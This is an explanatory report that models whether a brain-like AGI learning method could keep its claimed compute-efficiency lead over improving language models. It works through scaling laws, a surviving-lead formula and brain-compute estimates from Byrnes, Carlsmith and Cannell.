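# Whether a more efficient brain-like learning method could keep its lead while language models improve

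## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, are the established way to build general-purpose AI. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural-network design that replaced earlier designs in 2017 and 2018. Some researchers expect a different learning method, modelled on the human brain, to overtake them. It would need far less computing power to do the same work. In this report, language models are the incumbent and the new method is the challenger. The incumbent is itself getting more efficient, so the challenger may not keep its lead long enough for the lead to be useful.

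As an invented example, suppose a small group finds the core idea of the challenger this year, and early tests suggest that it needs a hundredth of the computing that a language model needs. Somebody still has to tune the idea, write software that runs it fast on real chips, and train it at a competitive size, which could take years. Meanwhile, the incumbent's engineers keep finding savings of their own. By the time the challenger is ready, its hundredfold advantage will be over a language model that nobody uses any more. Its lead over the incumbent of that time, which is the lead that matters, will be smaller and may be gone.

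Forecasters care about the answer because it bears on when and how suddenly very capable AI will arrive. Safety researchers care because they must decide which kind of AI to prepare for, and precautions designed for language models may not suit a system that learns differently.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The challenger has a starting lead: when someone finds its core idea, it needs less computing than the incumbent for the same result.
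2. The incumbent improves at some yearly rate, so it needs less computing for that result each year.
3. The challenger needs some years to mature before it can compete.
4. Both methods compete on the same tasks.

People dispute every one of them. The starting lead is a conjecture, since nobody has built the brain-like system. Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* introduces as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, makes the best-developed case for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guessed that a brain-like system would need a thousand times less computing than developers used to train language models in 2022. The date matters because the argument is that the lead could shrink as language models improve. A reader commented on the essay that several recent rivals to the transformer have matched it without substantially beating it.

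The yearly rate at which language models improve is just as open to argument. The usual estimates are that the computing needed for a given result falls several-fold a year, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in small training runs. The rate can also change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain used OpenAI's record of its models' error in predicting unseen code. They found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

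Byrnes thinks it would take very little work, perhaps two years at most, to get from the first impressive brain-like system to one that far exceeds humans. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the same essay, expects weaker versions to come first, to run on very large clusters, and perhaps to work in combination with language models. He compares this with the development of language models, whose core ideas would fit in a 30-page guide but which still took many years of research to reach their present state. Byrnes counts his two years from the point when the new method already does something that language models can't, and he concedes that getting that far takes a lot of work. In the third premise, the time to maturity begins earlier, with the core idea, so even someone who accepts Byrnes's two years could expect a long maturation.

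Byrnes departs furthest from the argument over its premise that both methods can do the same tasks. *Foom & Doom 1* takes up the popular objection that language models will reach superintelligence "before any other paradigm can even put its shoes on", and Byrnes replies that they will never reach it. If that is right, the brain-like method could do some tasks that language models can't, and a shrinking efficiency lead on the other tasks would hardly matter. Byrnes states this reply as a belief, doesn't argue for it in the essay, and allows that it could be wrong.

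### What training a language model involves

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, software feeds it an enormous body of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the many other techniques used in a modern system as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

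In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated FLOP, used to train a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Because this figure is a count of operations, it doesn't depend on how long the training lasted or how much it cost.

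Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and complete certainty gives 0. Do this for each of the N tokens to be predicted in a test text and average the results:

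L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Loss also leaves out whatever the reinforcement learning stage adds, as Kaplan points out. It is a score for prediction and not for getting a job done, although Raschka finds it striking how well it still tracks the performance that people perceive in practice.

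A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to training compute. Researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, plot the loss of each one, and draw the curve that fits the points best. In the simplest version

L = a × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute and a and b are constants that come from the fit. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold would take about 11% off what remained. Fuller versions add the size of the model, the quantity of data, and a floor below which the loss can't go.

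Each learning method has its own scaling curve. Byrnes points to a well-known 2020 scaling-law paper in which transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, have different curves, and concludes that today's curves are no guide to a very different algorithm. That seems right, but it means a new method's curve could lie far below the language-model curve or above it, and nobody will know which until someone trains a few models with that method.

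### What an efficiency gain is

Suppose the old method of training a model reaches a loss of 2.0 after 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a new method reaches the same loss after 1 × 10²⁴. The new method needs a third of the operations, so its efficiency gain is a factor of three. A lab could use the new method to reach the same loss with fewer operations, or it could use all 3 × 10²⁴ operations and get a better model, which the old method would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations to produce. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the term "effective compute" for this last figure, the product of efficiency gain and actual training compute. The challenger's starting lead is an efficiency gain in this sense, with the incumbent as the old method.

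On the curve above, with b at 0.05, that better model would have a loss of about 1.89. A 5% difference in loss can therefore correspond to a threefold difference in compute, which is one reason people who follow these numbers care about small changes in them.

The example assumes that the gain is the same at every scale of training, but Epoch AI warns that it may not be. If the new method's curve is steeper than the old one's, the saving is small for small models and grows with compute, which makes it a scale-dependent gain. The saving can also shrink as compute grows. A challenger's inventors will almost certainly measure their starting lead on small models first, and they may learn little from that about the lead at full size.

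The comparison also depends on which result the two methods have to match. Better training data can raise a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning without lowering its loss on a fixed text by much. The same improvement might then count as a large efficiency gain if measured by test scores but almost none if measured by loss.

### Algorithms, chips and budgets

When this year's language model is better than last year's, some of the credit goes to better algorithms, some to cheaper or faster chips, and some to developers who spent more money. News reports and even technical discussions often run these together. As a rough piece of bookkeeping,

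effective compute = efficiency gain × operations per dollar × dollars spent

and each factor can grow while the other two stand still. Improvements in data usually go in with the algorithms, under the first factor, because they too cut the compute that a given result requires.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (Byrnes, 2026) compares the cost of training two models. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after training that cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this fall combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that fits the software more closely to the chips, and 8 from better data. Byrnes offers the split as a plausibility check and reports no experience of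 training language models, so the individual numbers deserve little weight. Still, hardware prices clearly account for part of the fall, so treating the whole factor of 600 as progress in algorithms would overstate that progress.

That example leaves out budgets because it fixes the result and covers only what it takes to reach it. Budgets matter a great deal at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered 231 models and attributed 60–95% of the improvement in their performance to greater compute and more training data, and the other 5–40% to new algorithms.

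Gains in algorithms are not always easy to separate from gains in computing power. Byrnes gives the example of a lab that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then write better software and bring it back to 60%. Someone inside the lab might well record this as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, while someone outside would see only that the lab now has more computing power. An estimate of progress that included both would count the same improvement twice.

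The challenger's efficiency lead shrinks as the incumbent becomes more efficient, though perhaps not by the full amount of the incumbent's gain, since some of that gain comes from better data, which a challenger that also learned from text could use. Cheaper chips help both methods and don't change the ratio between them, except to the extent that chipmakers design the chips around transformers, which they do to some degree. Larger budgets don't change the ratio either, but they do affect which system is better. For example, a challenger that is ten times as efficient as the incumbent but has a hundredth of its training compute has only a tenth of its effective compute.

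### Brain-like AGI

The most discussed challenger is brain-like AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can figure things out and get things done across roughly the range that adult humans can. A brain-like AGI would do so using "similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain", as Byrnes writes in the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. It wouldn't have to copy a brain neuron by neuron, and in the first post of the series, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes leaves open whether the resemblance would extend to the level of neurons at all. The idea draws on the two-part picture of the brain that Byrnes gives in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026). More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, begins life producing useless outputs and learns from experience. Byrnes takes the cortex to run more or less one learning algorithm throughout.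 The hypothalamus and brainstem come with circuits set by evolution and, among other things, send reward signals to the learning part, much as a programmer sets the reward in reinforcement learning. A human brainstem might reward social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms end up doing very different things. Nobody has built a brain-like AI with general intelligence. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works either, and that there are dozens of conflicting theories, some of them supported by toy simulations.

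Such a system would also be hard to place on a language model's scaling curve. Byrnes doesn't expect it to get its abilities by imitating human text, and compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch by practice. A brain-like system's loss on unseen text might be poor, or might not be a meaningful measure, even if the system were a capable scientist. Comparing it with a language model would mean choosing a job that both can do and counting the compute used to train each, which won't be possible until a brain-like system can do the job.

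## How to calculate what is left of a lead

The basic calculation uses four numbers. L is the starting lead (not the loss, as in the scaling law above). The compute the incumbent needs falls by a factor of g each year, and the compute the challenger needs falls by a factor of h. T is the maturation time in years.

Pick a result that both methods can reach, and suppose the incumbent needs C operations for it on the day somebody finds the challenger's core idea. The challenger then needs C/L. A year later the incumbent needs C/g, the year after that C/g², and after T years C/g^T. Over the same T years the challenger's requirement falls to C/(L × h^T). Divide the incumbent's requirement by the challenger's and C drops out:

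surviving lead = L × (h/g)^T

If the challenger doesn't improve at all while it matures, h is 1 and the surviving lead is L/g^T. The lead is gone when this reaches 1, which happens after

T = ln L / ln g

years. The table gives that break-even time for three leads and three rates.

| Incumbent's yearly gain, g | Lead of 10 | Lead of 100 | Lead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years |
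| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

The rates are illustrative. According to Epoch AI, the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 a year, so the table could have included more extreme ones. Within each row, every extra factor of ten in the lead adds the same number of years. Very large leads are therefore less durable than they sound. At g = 10, a millionfold lead lasts six years.

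### A worked case

Suppose a new learning method is 1,000 times as efficient as today's language models, but needs four years to mature and doesn't improve in that time. If language models become three times as efficient each year, the lead falls to 333 after one year, 111 after two, 37 after three and 12 after four. The new method comes to market still twelve times as efficient as the language models of the day. If nothing else changes, language models will catch up 2.3 years later.

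If the challenger improves twofold a year, the lead shrinks by a third each year instead of two thirds. A lead of 1,000 then falls to about 198 after four years, and it is gone after 17 years instead of 6.3.

So h deserves as much attention as g. The challenger gets some of its improvement from work on language models, such as better data that it can also learn from. If better data accounts for a factor of 1.5 in each year's threefold gain, then h is at least 1.5, and the thousandfold lead is still about 62-fold or more after four years. A young method might also improve faster than an old one, since nobody has yet made the easy improvements to it. With h = 4 and g = 3, the lead would grow to about 3,160-fold over the same period. The lead shrinks only if h is smaller than g, and people who argue that it will shrink don't always state this assumption.

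A guess about how little compute the finished challenger will need already includes the gains from tuning, so h should be 1 in the formula to avoid counting those gains twice. What is left of a lead also depends on its starting date. A lead over the language models of 2022, like the one Byrnes guesses at, has been shrinking since then, whether or not anybody has started work on the challenger.

### Which number matters most

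The next table starts from the worked case, where the surviving lead is 12, and changes one input at a time. These ranges are illustrative too. A result below 1 means the incumbent has become the more efficient method.

| Input | Range tried | Surviving lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting lead, L | 100 to 10,000 | 1.2 to 123 |
| Maturation time, T | 8 years to 2 years | 0.15 to 111 |
| Incumbent's yearly gain, g | 10 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 350 |
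| Challenger's yearly gain, h | 1 to 2 | 12 to 198 |

Varying L across its hundredfold range changes the answer by a factor of 100. Varying T across its range, which is only fourfold, changes the answer by a factor of more than 700, and varying g changes it by a factor of about 3,500. Errors in g compound because g enters the formula once for every year of maturation, while L enters only once. At g = 3, doubling the starting lead makes up for only seven and a half months of delay.

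Over these ranges g matters most, but how much it matters depends on T. If the challenger matured in one year, between 100 and 769 of the thousandfold lead would remain for any g from 1.3 to 10, so the exact value of g would matter little. Over eight years, the lead would still be above 100 at the low end of that range, but at the high end it would have disappeared years earlier. For judging whether a lead will last, estimating g and T is probably more useful than settling whether the lead starts at 1,000 or 3,000.

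### If the incumbent's improvements run out

Under the formula, the incumbent improves at the same rate forever. If language-model researchers can instead cut its compute requirement by at most a further factor of G, a lead of at least L/G survives, provided the challenger gets no worse. With L = 1,000 and G = 100, the challenger keeps at least a tenfold lead however long it takes to mature. At g = 3, the incumbent takes 4.2 years to reach this limit, so the worked case at four years doesn't change. At eight years, the limit raises the surviving lead from 0.15 to 10.

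Progress probably slows as it approaches a limit. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, software efficiency grows more slowly as it nears an upper bound, which users can set to match their own beliefs. Such a slowdown helps the challenger well before the incumbent reaches the ceiling. For example, if the incumbent's gain starts at threefold a year and its growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to a ceiling of 100, measured in powers of ten, then after four years the incumbent has gained a factor of about 17, instead of the 81 it would have gained at a constant rate. The challenger's remaining lead is then 59 instead of 12.

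Nobody knows G. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects a further thousandfold gain in training efficiency over about a decade, assuming efficiency and compute keep growing in the same ratio as before. Gains could go further, but if they stopped there, L/G for a thousandfold lead would be 1, and the challenger would have no guaranteed advantage. The projected gain is only about twofold a year, though, so a thousandfold lead would still be about 63-fold after four years.

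### If the incumbent has more computing power

If the incumbent has B times as much training compute as the challenger, the challenger comes out ahead only if its surviving lead is greater than B. The twelvefold lead in the worked example would be enough against an incumbent with ten times the compute, but far too small against one with a hundred times.

B also grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Part of that growth comes from cheaper chips, which the challenger's developers can also buy. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so B grows at roughly that rate if the challenger's backers spend the same sum every year while the incumbent's follow the trend. An item on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly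 $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

If both methods start with equal budgets, which is a generous assumption for the challenger, and the incumbent's budget grows 3.5-fold a year relative to the challenger's, B is about 150 after four years. A lead of 12 then gives the challenger about a twelfth of the incumbent's effective compute, while the lead of 198, from the case where h = 2, keeps it slightly ahead. Spending and efficiency together raise the incumbent's effective compute 10.5-fold a year relative to the challenger's budget, so a thousandfold lead lasts 2.9 years, compared with 6.3 years if only efficiency improved. Budget growth contributes slightly more to the incumbent's gain than better algorithms do.

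That growth may not last. Some of it came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027 on the current trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that the top labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and that once the labs hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. If the incumbent's compute grew only as fast as chip sales, B would grow about 1.7-fold a year against a challenger with a fixed budget and reach about 8 after four years, so the lead of 12 would be enough.

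B could also shrink suddenly, because it depends on who uses which method. If a company with one of the largest clusters adopted the challenger, B would drop to about 1.

### If the lead depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues define an efficiency gain as a function f(C), where the new method trained with C/f(C) operations matches the old method trained with C. The starting lead, which this report has so far treated as a single number, can therefore vary with C, and "a hundredfold lead" means that f(C) is 100 at one particular C.

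Researchers can read this function off the two methods' scaling curves. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares network designs this way. At one point marked on the curves, a conventional design needs 2.2 times as much compute as a "looped" one, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. The ratio could differ at other points.

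The simple scaling law shows how much this can matter. Let the incumbent's loss fall as C^(−b) and the challenger's as C^(−b′). Set the two losses equal, solve for the challenger's compute, and the lead turns out to vary with the incumbent's compute as

C^(1 − b/b′)

When the exponents are equal, the lead is the same at every scale. If b is 0.05 and b′ is 0.04, the challenger's curve is a little flatter, and each ten-thousandfold increase in compute divides the lead by ten. A challenger that was ten times as efficient in tests at 10²⁰ operations would then have no lead left at 10²⁴, a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and beyond that point the incumbent would be ahead. If b′ were about 0.067 instead, the tenfold lead would grow to about a hundredfold at 10²⁴. You couldn't tell the two cases apart from tests at 10²⁰ operations alone.

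Language-model research has parallels to both patterns. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work showing the opposite pattern for filtering training data, which helps at low compute, while at high compute it is best not to filter at all.

The incumbent's yearly gain has the same problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the gain looks like a factor of about 3. But if the company used the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods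 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5. Over four years, a thousandfold lead would fall to 12 at the higher rate and to 26 at the lower one. Both rates are correct, but they apply at different scales, so a forecaster has to know which one is in the formula.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

"Catching up with language models" can mean matching a particular language model, such as the best one on the day the challenger's core idea appeared, or matching the best one available when the challenger is ready.

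*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws a closely related distinction between two effects of better methods and chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a higher level of performance. Developers with the most compute also benefit from this, so they can stay ahead even as others gain access to what they had before. The paper's basic model assumes that every developer has the same methods. A challenger with its own method breaks that assumption, but it still matters whether the challenger must reach a fixed level of performance or keep up with the leading developers.

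In the worked case, the challenger can match the best language model from the start of the period but not the newest ones. Suppose that the original model took C operations to train, and that after four years the challenger's developers still have a budget of C. They could match that model with a thousandth of their budget, however much language models have improved since. This is a twelfth of the compute that anyone using a language model would now need to match it. Against the newest language models, though, they have only about a twelfth of the effective compute, because language model developers now have methods 81 times as efficient and a budget 150 times as large. With their full budget, the challenger's developers would match the language models of about a year earlier.

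The two targets also call for different values of g. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* distinguishes catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached, from the rate at which better algorithms advance the frontier. Catch-up may be faster because developers can use an existing strong model to generate training data for a smaller one, and they know the level is attainable. The analysis estimates catch-up at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a method that needed a thousandth of the compute to reach a fixed level would keep its lead for 1.7 to 2.5 years. These rates do not apply to the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

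Which target matters depends on the concern. If some level of ability is dangerous in itself, the date when a small group can afford to reach it with the new method depends on L, h and the group's budget, but not on g. Predicting which method the leading systems will use also requires g and B. The distinction matters less for tasks where extra ability stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The best programs for that task have almost stopped improving, so a later method could match them however long it took to mature.

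## What lead is claimed for brain-like methods

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Byrnes has GPT-4 in mind, and a thousandth of its training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations. Byrnes also thinks that something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed.

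The two versions roughly agree. The Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming chip in Byrnes's earlier work on this subject, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second and would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10²² operations. With low-precision arithmetic, chips of its generation can reach about 10¹⁵ a second, cutting the time to under eight months. Byrnes imagines developers instead using about ten data-centre chips and finishing in a couple of weeks.

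### From synapses to a graphics chip

The reasoning behind these figures is in an older post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). Its starting point is that the amount of computing a human brain does is an upper bound on what human-level intelligence needs, assuming engineers can find a method about as good as the brain's.

To estimate that amount, Byrnes uses a calculation from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per crossing, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain. Byrnes prefers values near the bottom of each range (10¹⁴ synapses, closer to 0.1 signals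 a second, one operation per crossing) and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Byrnes thinks a chip might need less computation, because someone who understood the brain's method could program it directly instead of simulating neurons. Simulating neurons would be like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes a laptop orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly. Byrnes would divide the estimate by perhaps 100 for this, but admits that the number isn't justified in the post. Brains also use some of their computation for things like smell, which an AI scientist could do without. Given all this, Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ operations a second is a very conservative upper bound on what the chip would need, and an RTX 4090 comes close to that speed.

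That is the computing needed to run the system. For training, Byrnes notes that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 6 × 10²², some 300 times less than GPT-4's training. The later claim of a thousandfold lead is therefore a little bolder than the upper bound implies. But it is far more cautious than Byrnes's full discount would allow, since another factor of 100 would put the lead in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

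Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit on the 16-gigabyte graphics card the post assumed. A reader then brought up Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books nearly word for word, and in 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. Byrnes kept the headline estimate but lists memory among the ways it could be wrong. If an AI needs storage for every synapse, it would require 10 to 100 terabytes, or hundreds to thousands of such cards. Jacob Cannell, who has worked on both neuroscience and GPU programming, told Byrnes that training would take roughly 1,000 GPUs because of memory rather than arithmetic.

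The 2023 post gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that the knowledge of how to build such an AI has been widespread for three years. So if the thousandfold figure rests on this reasoning, it describes a fully developed brain-like method after several years of tuning, and h in the formula should be 1.

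### Other estimates and the leads they imply

Byrnes's figure is near the low end of what others have proposed. At Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a billion seconds of life (about 32 years) comes to 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, with 10²⁴ in the middle. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ for a thirty-year human "training run". When Byrnes wrote the hardware post, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second just to run a human-level AI, about 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes wondered whether the forecasters were picturing a scaled-up language model.

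To turn these estimates into leads, the table divides the training compute of recent language models by each estimate for the brain. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is the largest that Epoch AI lists as known, but newer models have probably passed it. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

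| Estimate | Operations to train | Ratio to GPT-4 | Ratio to Grok 4 | Ratio to the 2026 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10²² | 1,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| Carlsmith, low | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 | 130,000 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 | 13 |
| Cannell, low | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁵ | 2 | 50 | 130 |

All of these leads assume an algorithm that nobody has. Within each column they differ by a factor of up to 10,000, because Carlsmith's ranges span a factor of 100 for the number of signals and another factor of 100 for the computation per signal.

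The ratios also grow 65-fold from GPT-4 to the guess for 2026, but only because developers trained with more compute. The shrinking-lead argument depends on how much compute a language model needs to reach a given result. By that measure the lead has been shrinking, since a model as good as GPT-4 takes less compute to train now than it did in 2022.

A ratio in the table measures the efficiency lead only if the language model is about as able as the brain-like system would be. If Grok 4 is less able than a person, matching a person would take a language model more compute than Grok 4 took, and the lead on Byrnes's estimate is larger than 25,000. If Grok 4 is more able, the lead is smaller. It isn't obvious which is true. Cannell wrote that GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any one human but seemed to lack much of an expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and one could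 say something similar of later models.

Cannell used much the same arithmetic as Byrnes but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Cannell expected AGI to need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, because artificial networks trained with 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations already showed much of human intelligence. If so, brain-like methods never had much of a lead over language models.

Greenblatt expects weaker versions to come first. The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* describes a stage at which a brain-like AI needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, that is 10²⁷ operations, about as many as the biggest language-model runs of 2026 use. Unless language models need far more than that to match an expert, L would start close to 1, and any lead would have to come from the challenger's later improvement, h.

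### Where the lead would have to come from

It isn't clear that the brain needs less computation than a language model. In the 2023 post, Byrnes supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thought takes 3 × 10¹² operations. A forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹. By this very loose comparison, GPT-3 already needed only a tenth as many operations per thought as the brain in 2020.

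The brain looks efficient because it needs so little running before it is competent. Its training takes twenty times as much computation as a year of use. For the same ratio in AI, Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million, probably extrapolated from language models. If a brain-like system had that ratio and ran at 10¹⁴ operations a second, its training would take around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times what Grok 4 took. Byrnes had no great explanation for the difference and was inclined to say only that different algorithms are different.

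The claimed lead in training compute is therefore mostly a claim about sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Byrnes has said that the main reason for expecting low compute is the estimate of how much computing the brain does, not sample efficiency. But turning that estimate into a figure for training compute requires multiplying it by the length of a lifetime, and a lifetime is long enough for training only because the brain is sample-efficient.

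People appear to be far more sample-efficient than language models. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) disputes the idea that this gap points to a much better algorithm yet to be found. It argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would usually take more compute.

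People don't learn new tasks from scratch. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, then replaced or hid the visual cues that showed what the objects were. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but took over 20 without those cues. A learning program that had never relied on most of the cues was barely affected by their removal. So when a person learns a game faster than a program, part of the person's lead comes from what they already knew about things like ladders and monsters.

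A child also takes in much more than words. By the essay's estimate, the information that leaves a child's eyes in the first 12 years is about 15 times the information in a frontier text corpus. Byrnes answers that deafblind people miss nearly all of this information and are still basically as competent as anyone else, except where sight or hearing is directly relevant. So the volume of sensory data seems unlikely to explain much.

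The essay's argument from size is harder to dismiss. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain, with about 150 trillion synapses, may be about 15 times larger than one of the largest language models if we count a synapse as a parameter. Human lifetimes are short, and evolution could add synapses more easily than years, so the brain became a huge network that learns from little data. Developers have had plenty of text and limited compute, so they built smaller networks and trained them for longer. Cannell likewise argues that roughly the same compute can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience or a model a hundredth of the size for far longer.

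Cannell estimates that humans think at about ten tokens a second, or 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. A common rule of thumb is that training a transformer takes six operations per parameter per token. A brain-sized transformer with 150 trillion parameters would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to learn from one lifetime of tokens, nearly half of what GPT-4 took. Such a transformer might be very sample-efficient but have almost no lead in compute.

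Byrnes concedes that this story is coherent but doesn't believe it. Brains learn all the time, they plan with a model of the world, they don't learn by imitation the way language models do, and the wiring of the cortex looks nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are real, but we can't infer from them how much compute a system with them would need.

### What existing methods have shown

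Byrnes suspects that the brain learns by an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning. If so, the most similar existing programs are those that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. The essay reports good results from two of them. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where a typical human scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 of 26 games. It did badly at games that require long exploration before any reward, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* against about 70,000 for a human.

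Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Finding diamonds takes thousands of decisions in a row. Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed earlier methods that had used a hundred times as much data.

These are savings in data, and they don't show that the programs used less compute than a transformer would for the same job. Dreamer 4's model of the game is itself a transformer. Imagined practice also takes compute. AlphaZero, for example, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, the 40 million would still matter for understanding how the system learns. They would also add to the compute it used, because the machine would still have to calculate every simulated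 game.

Data and compute don't always trade off in this way. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, and it then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. That saved both data and compute, but the gain was far smaller than a thousandfold, and it improved a language model rather than a brain-like method.

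Other researchers have tried to copy the brain's learning rule. Language models learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to an error. The brain almost certainly learns differently, since neurons have no obvious way to send such precise signals backwards. In predictive coding, the best-known alternative, each layer of a network predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and learns from its local errors. Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle into a stable state, nudges it towards the right answer, and lets it settle again. Target propagation gives each layer its own target.

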